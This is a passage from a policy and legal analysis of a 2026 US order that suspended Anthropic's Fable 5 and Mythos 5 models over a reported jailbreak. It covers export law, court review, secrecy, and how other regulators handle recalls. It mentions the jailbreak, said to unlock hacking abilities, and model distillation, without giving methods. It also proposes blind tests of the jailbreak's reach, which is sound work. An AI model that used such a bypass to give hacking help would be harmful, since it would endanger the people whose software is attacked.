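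Officials would still have to show that access is an export, and their best argument is distillation, which here means training a competing model on Fable 5's answers. The competing model gains some of Fable 5's abilities even though its developer never sees the weights. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories distill its models, so it would struggle to dismiss the danger in court.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues, by analogy with the export rules on software, that a chat with a model should not count as a transfer of the model just because chats can be used for distillation. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code for a computer to run. Giving source code to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export. Giving them object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it through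 slow and difficult work.

The analogy is imperfect because large-scale distillation may be easier than reconstructing a complicated program. But distillation takes a huge number of questions, so the argument supports limiting bulk use far better than it supports barring a single French engineer. The argument also applies to every strong hosted model, including those the department did not restrict.

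Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead identify the technical characteristics that make a model dangerous and publish a temporary control on all models that have them. The Treasury's sanctions powers already cover some cloud services for Russia, but an exemption for "informational materials" might protect a model's answers.

### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill before Congress would settle part of the dispute. In January 2026, five months before the order, the House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22 (The Lobby News, *Remote Access Security Act*). The bill would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, including a cloud service, if the commerce secretary determines that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

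Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a Senate version of the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) the month before. The House bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

Critics of the order see the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power, because Congress would otherwise have no reason to grant it. The bill is some evidence of that, but courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress hasn't passed, and lawmakers sometimes legislate to confirm a power that the department may already have. The three advisory opinions are stronger evidence because they state the department's own position.

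If the bill became law, a future secretary would have a much firmer legal basis for an order like the one in June. The secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, in a classified setting if necessary, but would not need their approval. The bill doesn't give the company any right to see the evidence, and it keeps the limits on judicial review.

### The only lawsuit

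Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, the US legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against its enforcement.

Legion employs developers who work from Canada. In its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion stressed that Anthropic had cut off access only under threat of enforcement, and argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform. Legion also argued that Fable 5 counts as informational material, which the sanctions law protects.

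A week later the government withdrew the controls, and Legion dropped the case before a judge ruled on any of this. Spencer Fane, the firm that called the settlement a ceasefire, represented Legion, so its criticism of the order is partly advocacy. In the firm's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

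If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued that there was nothing left to decide. In *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed an arms exporter's appeal as moot after the State Department ended its policy of refusing licences to the company.

But the government can't always escape a lawsuit by stopping what it was doing. In FBI v. Fikre (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his case after the government took him off the No Fly List, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on. Legion could have made a similar argument using Lutnick's letter of 30 June. In the letter's final paragraph, which Spencer Fane quotes, Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider "the necessity of reimposing a license requirement" if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke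 its commitments.

### How little a court may review

Someone who thinks a US agency has acted unlawfully normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act requires agencies to consult the public before making most rules, and it lets judges strike down decisions that are arbitrary or that the agency's own record doesn't support. Section 4821(a) of the export law, as printed by GovInfo, exempts most decisions under that law from both the consultation requirement and this judicial review.

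The predecessor statute had a similar exemption. ACUS, a federal body that studies administrative procedure, concluded that that exemption made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable".

As a result, some of the best evidence against the June order might have had little weight in court. Anthropic said that eight weaker models could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Under the ordinary rules, a judge could have asked why the department acted despite that, but under the export law an order can stand even if the evidence for it is weak. A company can get a hearing before the department imposes a civil penalty, but only by defying the order first and risking prosecution.

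Judges can still stop an agency that acts entirely outside its powers, through what lawyers call ultra vires review, but the standard is very demanding. The Commerce Department put Changji Esquel, a textile company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on a list of foreign companies that cannot freely receive US exports, over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the department had exceeded its powers because the export law did not allow such restrictions over human rights. Katsas (2022), writing for the D.C. Circuit, asked whether the department had broken "clear and mandatory legal limits", and the court refused to suspend the listing.

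FedEx lost a similar challenge that month, in an opinion by Millett (2022). It had objected to the department penalising carriers for helping with exports they did not know were illegal. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared ultra vires claims, which argue that an agency exceeded its legal authority, to a Hail Mary pass in American football because they rarely succeed.

A court can therefore leave a weak legal interpretation in place. A judge might agree with the Harvard Law Review essay that access to Fable 5 isn't an export, but still conclude that the statute doesn't rule out the department's view clearly enough. A challenger would probably do better to argue that the department skipped the process for identifying an emerging technology, because that requirement is more definite. The government would reply that it had a second legal ground that didn't depend on that process.

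Moloney (2025) found that decisions about the list that included Changji Esquel are often opaque and slow, with limited judicial review. Companies on that list are foreign and often have little political support in Washington. The June order applied the same system to an American company and its domestic customers.

### Ralls and the right to see unclassified evidence

The exemption does not prevent claims under the Constitution. The most useful precedent for a company in Anthropic's position is the Ralls case. In 2012 Ralls, a US company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. CFIUS, a government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, objected, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell. The company never saw the evidence against it.

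In Ralls v. CFIUS (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the law barring courts from reviewing the president's decision did not bar a claim that the procedure was unfair. The court said Ralls should have received notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before the government took its property, but had no right to see classified material. It sent the case back so that Ralls could have a fairer process, but did not find that the president was wrong or return the company's wind farms. The two sides settled in 2015.

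Anthropic could have cited this decision to argue that the department had to give it any unclassified evidence the department had used. That would probably have included Amazon's report, which Anthropic was free to show to Moussouris, and any unclassified tests by CAISI. A formal copy would at least have confirmed which jailbreak the order was about. The NSA's assessment and any intelligence about Chinese access to Mythos might well have stayed secret.

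The government would have had two serious answers. First, the Supreme Court has long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, so Anthropic might not have had a property right in its foreign sales. Second, Ralls had lost property inside the United States. Anthropic could reply that the order also restricted what it did in the United States, with its own staff and servers.

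The government could also argue that there was an emergency. Courts sometimes let officials act first and hold the hearing afterwards if waiting would be dangerous. A company might then get the evidence days or weeks after losing its product, and by then it may have settled. Ralls waited 22 months from the president's order to the appeals court's decision, whereas Fable 5 had a successor within three months.

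### TikTok and deference on national security

In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok and some of its users argued that the law violated their freedom of speech. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in TikTok v. Garland in January 2025. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and accepted the government's concern that China could use the app to collect data on about 170 million Americans.

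The government did not have to prove that China had already done this. The justices gave substantial weight to the government's judgement about a future risk to national security. If a court took the same approach to an AI model, the company could not win just by pointing out that nobody had yet used the jailbreak to cause harm.

The government had also submitted classified evidence that TikTok and its lawyers could not see, but the Court said it based its decision on the public record alone. Justice Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion, writing that secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns". The Court did not forbid such evidence, and the D.C. Circuit has let the government rely on classified material that only the judges could read. Still, the decision shows that the government can win a major security case using only evidence its opponent has seen.

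The public record in June was much more limited than in the TikTok case. Congress had debated TikTok for years, officials had negotiated with the company at length, and the law gave the company 270 days to find a buyer. Lutnick issued his letter after a few hours of phone calls and included no facts about the jailbreak. In court, officials would have had to explain the decision, probably in a sworn statement. Judges might have accepted a fairly modest explanation, but writing it would have forced the department to commit to a reason that Anthropic could answer.

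### What customers can do

A customer has a weaker case under Ralls than the company does, because the government did not act against the customer directly. In O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, even though they might have to move. Legion pointed to its contract for Fable 5, but a court could have treated its loss as a similar side effect of an order to someone else. Foreign customers outside the United States have an even weaker case, because they generally can't invoke the US Constitution.

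The TikTok case is slightly more encouraging for Fable 5's customers. TikTok's users sued in their own right, and the Court considered their free-speech claims along with the company's, although the users lost. Fable 5's customers could argue that the order interfered with their right to receive information or to use a tool for writing, but no court has decided whether that right covers answers from an AI model.

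Most customers would have to rely on their contracts for a remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy when the models disappeared. Spencer Fane explains that many contracts offer credits for a short technical fault and let the customer leave after a very long one, but that an 18-day shutdown by government order falls between the two. It advises customers to negotiate terms for such a shutdown, including help moving to another model and a requirement that the supplier warn them of a threatened order.

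Customers may themselves have to comply with the controls. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company could make a deemed export if its foreign employees can reach a restricted model through one of its tools, even indirectly. A bank that has built Fable 5 into its programming software would need to know which programmers are foreign nationals and whether the software automatically switches to the newest model.

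## Should a state act on evidence it does not disclose?

In June the government withheld its evidence from both the public and Anthropic. It did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted, and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not describe the jailbreak. A government may have a good reason not to publish a working attack, but that reason does not justify withholding it from the engineers who have to repair the model.

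### The case for acting first

The main argument for acting on undisclosed evidence is that harm may come before proof. Officials can confirm within hours that a bypass works, but they may need days to learn how far it reaches, and an attacker could exploit it in the meantime. This argument assumes that attackers have the technique or could soon find it. If only Amazon's researchers had known the method, the immediate danger would have been small. But Fox Business reported that five other companies had also found a workaround. If that is true, criminals could probably have found one too, which makes the case for acting quickly much stronger.

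The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the order's harshest critics, accepts this argument up to a point. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, he writes that the White House needs to be able to demand a model's removal and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency, but that somebody then has to check the claim. Although urgency justifies acting before the tests are finished, it is not a reason to withhold the results afterwards.

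A second argument for secrecy is that publishing a flaw can help others exploit it. Security researchers usually give a software maker time to repair a flaw before describing it in public, and officials could reasonably do the same with a jailbreak. This is a reason to withhold the exact prompts, but officials could still say what kind of harm they feared and whether they had tried the same tasks on other models. Secrecy is also less necessary once the company has repaired its model, though some may still be needed because the same prompts might work on a competitor's.

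Some evidence comes from intelligence sources, and publishing it could expose an informant or reveal that an agency is reading someone's messages. Semafor's report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos may rest on such evidence. Zvi cites The Verge as confirming that the report confused the June dispute with a brief incident from weeks before. Tom's Hardware mentions that outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the restricted model in April, but it isn't clear that this was the same incident. If The Verge is right and the suspicion influenced the order, Anthropic might have cleared up the confusion in one phone call, but the company says officials never raised the suspicion with it.

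Finally, a government has good reason to accept some false alarms, because it can reverse a suspension but nobody can undo a power cut or the theft of medical records. However, some harms from a suspension are also irreversible. Restoring the model does not undo a breach by attackers who used a flaw left unrepaired during the suspension. Alex Stamos, who led the open letter from security experts, told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States. The risk of irreversible harm is also a reason to suspend a model only if the suspension would reduce that risk.

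### What secrecy costs

Outsiders who cannot see the evidence have trouble telling a real danger from a mistake or a grudge. The Council on Foreign Relations called the cause of the order "hotly debated". In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, points out that Anthropic and Sacks gave incompatible accounts and that nothing public shows who was right.

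The government's history with Anthropic makes it reasonable to suspect a grudge. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that when Anthropic sued over the government's earlier actions, one court permanently blocked a key designation on constitutional and procedural grounds, but an appeals court upheld another designation, which still lets the Pentagon remove Anthropic's products from its systems. Neither ruling was about the June order, but after the first one it is fair to ask the government for more than its word when it acts against Anthropic.

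The reason Lutnick gave in his letter may also have been incomplete. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes, Amodei told Lutnick that evening, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the quotation is accurate, Lutnick also wanted Americans to lose access to Fable 5, and the risk of foreign military intelligence he cited doesn't explain that.

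The source of the evidence may have its own interests. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) notes that Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. These interests conflict, so it is hard to say which way Amazon would be biased. Anyone who has the prompt can check whether it works, so any bias is more likely to have affected what the researchers chose to test and how their managers described the result.

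In June the government received the description partly through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive to the treasury secretary. Zvi suspects that two people without technical training garbled the finding, though he relies partly on an anonymous source. If something like that happened, Anthropic's engineers could have spotted the error in a written summary.

Withdrawing a model takes it away from defenders as well as attackers. Krikorian says the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release with the help of Mythos Preview. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 bugs across 281 open-source projects, but only 97, about 6%, had patches. Krikorian concludes that the scarce resource is the capacity to sort and repair bugs. This slightly weakens his complaint, because a team with a long backlog can keep working for 18 days without finding more bugs. The withdrawal would still hurt a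 team that also used the model to write repairs.

Cyber defenders in partner countries lost access too, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, reportedly asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting even a close ally would be "completely illogical".

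The June order showed foreign customers that they can lose access overnight. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, lists night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption among the technologies for which strict US controls encouraged foreign alternatives. Foreign customers would therefore have worried about the order even if Lutnick had explained it fully. Secrecy adds to the problem because a hospital in Manchester can't tell what would trigger another shutdown, so it has to plan for one at any time.

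### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows which of these arguments matter most. Suppose officials are deciding whether to suspend a model, and let

- *p* be the probability that the danger is real;
- *h* be the harm per day if it is real;
- *m* be the share of that harm the suspension would prevent;
- *c* be the cost of the suspension per day, including what defenders lose.

The suspension is worth its cost when

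*p* × *m* × *h* > *c*.

The break-even probability is therefore *c* ÷ (*m* × *h*). In an invented example, *h* is 1,000 and *c* is 10, measured in whatever unit officials use to compare harms.

| Share of the harm prevented (*m*) | Break-even probability (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 100% |

If a suspension would prevent half the harm, officials should act on a 2% chance that the danger is real. They could not prove the danger publicly to critics of that standard, and they wouldn't need to. But if attackers can get nearly the same help from other models, so that a suspension prevents only 1% of the harm, it merely breaks even when officials are certain of the danger. If it prevents less than 1%, no evidence about the jailbreak would justify it.

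Much of the June dispute was about *m*. Anthropic's claim that weaker models could produce the same output implied that *m* was close to zero. Sacks wrote that the trusted partner and the government did not share Anthropic's opinion that the jailbreak wasn't serious (New Kerala, 2026), and he believed it unlocked abilities that an attacker could not easily get elsewhere. Krikorian thought an export control could provide "friction and time", which implies that *m* is small but above zero and falls as open-weight models catch up.

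The government's defenders can still argue that the technique might have worked on harder flaws. Zvi compares this to worrying about a bear that has left its cage but has so far eaten only two flowers.

Officials who aren't sure can average *m* over the possibilities. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that the technique reaches those harder flaws, which would make *m* 0.5, and a 70% chance that it doesn't, which would make it 0.01. The average is 0.157. If *p* is 10%, suspending the model prevents an expected 15.7 units of harm a day and causes 10, so officials should suspend it.

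They should also find out quickly which case they are in. If a test shows that *m* is 0.01, the suspension prevents only 1 unit a day and wastes the other 9. Two days of testing would then waste 18 units, and 18 days offline would waste 162. On these numbers, they should act before the evidence is complete, but test the model while it is offline.

### Checking the number without revealing the flaw

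Officials could learn most of what they need to know about *m* from a test on harder flaws. Zvi proposes running it on valuable real software with an unrepaired flaw that only Mythos could exploit, and giving the task to people who don't know where the flaw is. Some would use Fable 5 with the reported technique, and others Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

The testers could publish the result without publishing the jailbreak. For example, they could report that people using the technique succeeded on 12 of 20 programs, while people using the best other public model succeeded on 2. Readers would learn that the danger was real, but not which prompts to type or which programs were vulnerable. The testers would need to tell the software's owners about the flaws privately. Attackers would also learn from such a result that the technique was worth looking for, but Sacks had already said publicly on 13 June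 that a jailbreak existed.

Having a trusted person read the evidence is a quicker check than the experiment, though it can't replace it. CEPA relied on Moussouris's reading of Amazon's report when it criticised the order, and nobody had to publish the report.

Neither method works if the real worry is that a particular foreign group already has access. Then *m* depends on whether the group uses accounts that Anthropic can close, or has already copied enough of the model's answers to train its own model. Anthropic might be able to find this out from its logs, but officials would have to tell it whom to look for.

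### What the calculation leaves out

The formula compares suspension with doing nothing, although officials usually have milder options. Suppose a stricter classifier would prevent 40% of the harm at a daily cost of 2, while suspension would prevent 50% at a daily cost of 10. Suspension would then prevent an extra 10% of the harm for an extra cost of 8. With *h* still at 1,000, suspension is better than the classifier only if *p* is above 8%, compared with 2% when the alternative is doing nothing. A new classifier takes time to build, so this comparison is most useful after the first few days.

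Some costs also don't depend on how long the suspension lasts, so short precautionary suspensions are more expensive than they look. A foreign bank that signs with another supplier after three days won't necessarily come back when the suspension ends. If the loss of trust has a one-off cost of 200 units and *m* is 0.5, the break-even probability is about 4% for an 18-day suspension and about 15% for a three-day one.

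A very large estimate of harm can outweigh every other factor in the decision. If officials put *h* at 100,000 instead of 1,000, the case with *m* at 0.01 requires only a 1% chance of danger instead of certainty. Officials who keep their estimate secret can justify almost any suspension this way, perhaps without noticing. Disclosing the rough size of the harm they fear would let others see how much the decision depends on it.

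The sum also treats all gains and losses as interchangeable, although the people who lose a tool may not be the people the suspension protects. And it leaves out the question of who has the right to choose the numbers. If a secretary suspended a model out of spite and happened to prevent an attack, the gains might exceed the losses, but few people would want him to keep the power.

### How commentators judged the order

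Many of the order's critics accepted that a government should sometimes be able to stop a model. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, wrote that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight and that companies shouldn't decide alone what risks society bears. But it said the order had created the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials acted after the release, without formal tests or an agreed threshold. The old feud also made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

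CEPA likewise called for predictable oversight. It asked who decides when a threat is serious enough, how good the evidence must be and what process applies. It was also concerned about allied governments, which had learned that Washington could use access to AI as leverage in foreign policy.

The free-market critics were more worried about the intervention itself. In The Free Press, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that this kind of move "could cripple AI progress" in the United States and around the world. He thought the danger of a partly jailbroken Fable 5 was debatable. Cowen disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board.

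The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argued that the administration had imposed the mandatory approval that its own executive order disclaimed, with even less process. It also doubted that the restriction could work as an export control, since an American could still ask Fable 5 a question and send the answer abroad. Its main fear was that future administrations could use the same tool against any company they found inconvenient. Adam Thierer, an R Street fellow, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute predicted that companies would "slow-walk new models" if they never knew when the government might act (R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*).

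Frazier (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, judged the order in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* by what he considers the core principles of the rule of law. People should know the rules that apply to them early enough to comply. Officials should act only where they have clear authority and should treat like cases alike. Frazier concedes that governments often have to withhold information about enforcement, but thinks such secrecy conflicts with the rule of law when millions of people may lose access to a technology. In October his colleague Londono (2026) warned in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies still had few clear limits and put protected expression at risk.

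The administration's defenders talked mostly about Anthropic's conduct. Sacks presented the order as a reluctant response to a refusal and said "the ball is in Anthropic's court". An official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said Anthropic "came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork", and complained that it had released the model knowing a jailbreak was possible.

The official's complaint is too broad, because it would apply to every AI company, since they all know that their models could be jailbroken. Sacks makes the better argument that officials have few other ways to protect the public if a company refuses even a temporary withdrawal while they investigate a serious warning. Zvi thinks the technical case against Fable 5 was nonsense and that officials had not shown a danger, but he still believes, for reasons of political realism, that Anthropic should have taken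 the model down when the White House asked.

### The duty to give reasons

Several of these critics assume that a government owes people an explanation even when it has made the right decision. The philosopher Seth Lazar defends that assumption in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), a paper about governments and companies that make decisions with opaque computer systems. He does not discuss withdrawing AI models, but most of his argument applies to power of any kind.

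Lazar starts from the idea that power over other people threatens their freedom and their standing as equals. For its use to be acceptable, the powerful must normally have a good purpose, follow proper procedures, and have the right to make the decision, a right that in a democracy comes from the people's authorisation. Proper procedures include rules that people know in advance, consistent treatment of similar cases, and a chance for those affected to see the evidence and answer it.

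Lazar then argues that none of this works in secret. Citizens can't hold officials to rules if they can't find out whether the officials followed them. Authorisation resembles consent, and consent means little if people don't know what they are agreeing to. He imagines a town that secretly picks 1,000 residents to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, the passer-by can't tell whether the order comes from a constable or a busybody. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

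The powerful must therefore be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether they used their power properly. A justification invented afterwards is not enough, because it shows only that the decision was defensible. Citizens also need to know who made the decision, on what evidence and for what reasons. Lazar adds that a decision should be robust, so that a trivial change in circumstances would not have reversed it. The withdrawal of Fable 5 would fail that test if the model would have stayed online had Amodei come to the phone an hour earlier.

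The June order does badly on most of these points. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration had published no threshold, it still had not released its framework for frontier models as of 13 October, and outsiders did not know which models the framework covered. The government can partly defend its consistency, because it also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6.

Lazar thinks a sufficiently important aim can override publicity, so he could accept an unexplained order that prevented a catastrophe. But officials' word that theirs is such a case is not enough, because people outside government would need some evidence to believe it.

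His theory is less clear about foreigners. He thinks officials owe explanations partly to the people whose freedom they restrict, but mainly to the political community that authorises them. A British hospital that lost access to Fable 5 belongs to the first group but not the second, so on his view it has some claim to an explanation from the US government, but a weaker claim than an American voter has.

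### Whether institutions can check on the public's behalf

The usual reply is that the public does not have to see the evidence. Patients take medicines without reading the trial data, because a regulator has read them. Lazar accepts a version of this for military secrets. He would expect an army to explain its decisions in a secure setting to the representatives who oversee it, though not to the enemy. A state could handle a jailbreak or an intelligence report in the same way.

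Acting on undisclosed evidence works only if people have good reason to trust the institution. Lazar says we can tolerate an unexplained medical treatment because trials show that it works, because we trust our doctors, and because they want what we want. The agencies involved in June had no track record of withdrawing models for people to judge them by. The NSA had reportedly wanted export controls before the jailbreak came up, and White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews. The agencies may be right, but their assurance gives people little reason to believe them.

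People can also trust an institution on one question and not on another. Krikorian is inclined to believe those who saw the briefings on how dangerous the models were, but he still calls the shutdown reckless. Classified briefings may persuade people that Mythos 5 can break into networks and still not show that taking it offline was sensible.

Congress is the obvious body to hear the evidence in private. The House members who questioned Lutnick in June offered him a classified meeting. The new Congress will have more power to insist on one, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry.

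A hearing in 2027 would come too late for anyone who lost access in June. Democrats also have an interest in finding fault with the administration, and if the members who see the evidence split along party lines, the public will know little more than before. Members could reduce that risk by asking officials a narrow question and publishing the answer. For example, they could ask whether anyone in government tried Amazon's tasks on another model before Lutnick signed the letter. Officials could answer yes or no without revealing any prompts or intelligence sources.

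## Procedures that would make withdrawal legitimate

A government that can withdraw an AI model needs rules on how much danger justifies withdrawal, who checks the evidence, what the company gets to see, and when the restriction ends. In June 2026, US officials settled most of these questions by phone in one afternoon. The EU's AI Act and the US rules for medical devices and aircraft settle many of them in advance, and since June several people have proposed similar rules for AI models in the United States.

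### The American order and its unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, contains no procedure for withdrawing a model. The full text, printed in Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), deals with the weeks before a release. The director of the NSA uses a classified threshold to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom officials help choose. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

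The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer who took part would have no remedy under the order if officials ignored their own procedure.

The order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies would confirm reports of software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. This could have been useful in June, because jailbreak reports need much the same treatment, but the order set up nothing similar for them.

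The agencies finished the voluntary framework on 1 August. The White House announced this two days later without disclosing the document, the tests or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials showed the framework to selected technology companies but generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. In October, two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

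The US AI evaluation framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner listed the questions it left open, and no one had reported its publication by 4 December. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that nearly everything of substance in them was blacked out.

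The government has a fair reason to keep the test questions secret. If they were public, developers could train their models to pass, and rivals abroad would learn which abilities worry the NSA most. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, which is also secret. Publishing how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a company can object would not reveal any test questions.

The order also lets the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that nobody outside the agency can then catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments, since they have secure buildings and do not depend on money from AI companies.

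### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission much clearer powers over general-purpose models, and Articles 90 to 94 set out the steps. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can demand documents from the company and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can ask for access through the company's programming interface or, if necessary, for the source code.

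Article 93 then lets the Commission request that the company reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the Act, the AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. A company could then be fined for breaking commitments like the four Anthropic made to the US government in June, which carried no penalties.

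Article 94 takes its procedural rights from an older EU regulation on product safety checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a decision, explain how to appeal, and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

The Act's rules on evidence are weaker. The Commission can demand safety measures against a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not expressly attach that condition to a withdrawal, although a withdrawal is far more drastic. The EU courts would probably impose a similar condition, because they expect any such measure to be proportionate. Articles 90 to 94 also don't set an expiry date for a restriction or require the Commission to publish its reasons.

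The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, a month after Fable 5 returned, so there has been little time to see how they work. They would also have a narrower effect than the June order, because the Commission can remove a model only from the European market.

### How older recall laws handle emergencies

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a manufacturer to stop distributing a medical device immediately and tell doctors to stop using it, but only if the FDA finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm to health or death. Before issuing the order, the FDA gives the manufacturer a chance to consult it, and it must state its grounds in the order. The manufacturer can then have a hearing within ten days. If the FDA concludes after the hearing that its grounds were inadequate, it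 must cancel the order. Otherwise, it can extend the order to a full recall.

The FDA lists the medical device recalls it orders in a weekly public report, but it can delay the notice if the news might cause harmful anxiety and patients need to talk to their doctors first. It seldom has to order a recall, because most manufacturers recall faulty devices themselves.

Aviation regulators can act even faster. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in mid-flight. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel. In its emergency directive, the FAA identified the fault and the aircraft affected, and allowed each one to fly again once mechanics had inspected and repaired it by an approved method. The FAA approved that method on 24 January, 18 days after the grounding, a delay about as long as the one in June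 2026. The airlines knew what would end the grounding, even though they didn't know at first how long it would last.

Neither law fits a jailbreak perfectly. An attacker could use a published jailbreak immediately, whereas publishing an aircraft directive doesn't help anyone break a panel. The panel had also visibly come off, while in June the two sides disagreed about whether the flaw mattered at all. The medical device rules suit such a dispute better because they let the agency act on a probability and then require it to defend its finding within days.

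| | Executive Order 14409 | EU AI Act | Medical device orders | Emergency aircraft directives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No rule for released models; before release, hacking ability above a classified threshold | A breach of the rules or a systemic risk in the EU | Danger of serious harm to health or death | An unsafe condition in an aircraft |
| Standard of evidence | A classified benchmark | "Serious and substantiated concern", but only for safety measures | Reasonable probability | A finding that the fault is likely in other aircraft of the same design |
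| Who tests | The NSA and other agencies | The AI Office or independent experts | The FDA, often with the manufacturer's data | The FAA and the manufacturer |
| Notice and chance to fix | Up to 30 days of voluntary access before release | Ten working days to respond, except in an emergency | A chance to consult the FDA first | None, but aircraft fly again after an approved repair |
| Reasons, and who gets them | Assessments go to developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The company gets the exact grounds | The company gets the grounds with the order | Owners and operators first, then the public |
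| Review | No enforceable rights | Prompt review after an emergency decision; EU courts | Hearing within ten days; courts afterwards | Public comment afterwards; courts |
| Expiry | No rule | No fixed date | Ends if the grounds prove inadequate | Ends for each aircraft that passes |
| Later publication | Framework still secret | Not required by Articles 90 to 94 | Weekly list, with some delays | Official government journal |

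### The American proposals

Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that none of the main proposals in Congress had become law by late November. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it by then, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

That bill mainly covers the period before release. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. MeriTalk reports that the same review would apply after a "substantial modification", a phrase the Commerce Department would define. If the definition included adding a new safety classifier, a company might have to wait weeks for permission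 to fix a jailbreak, leaving users with the vulnerable version or no model at all.

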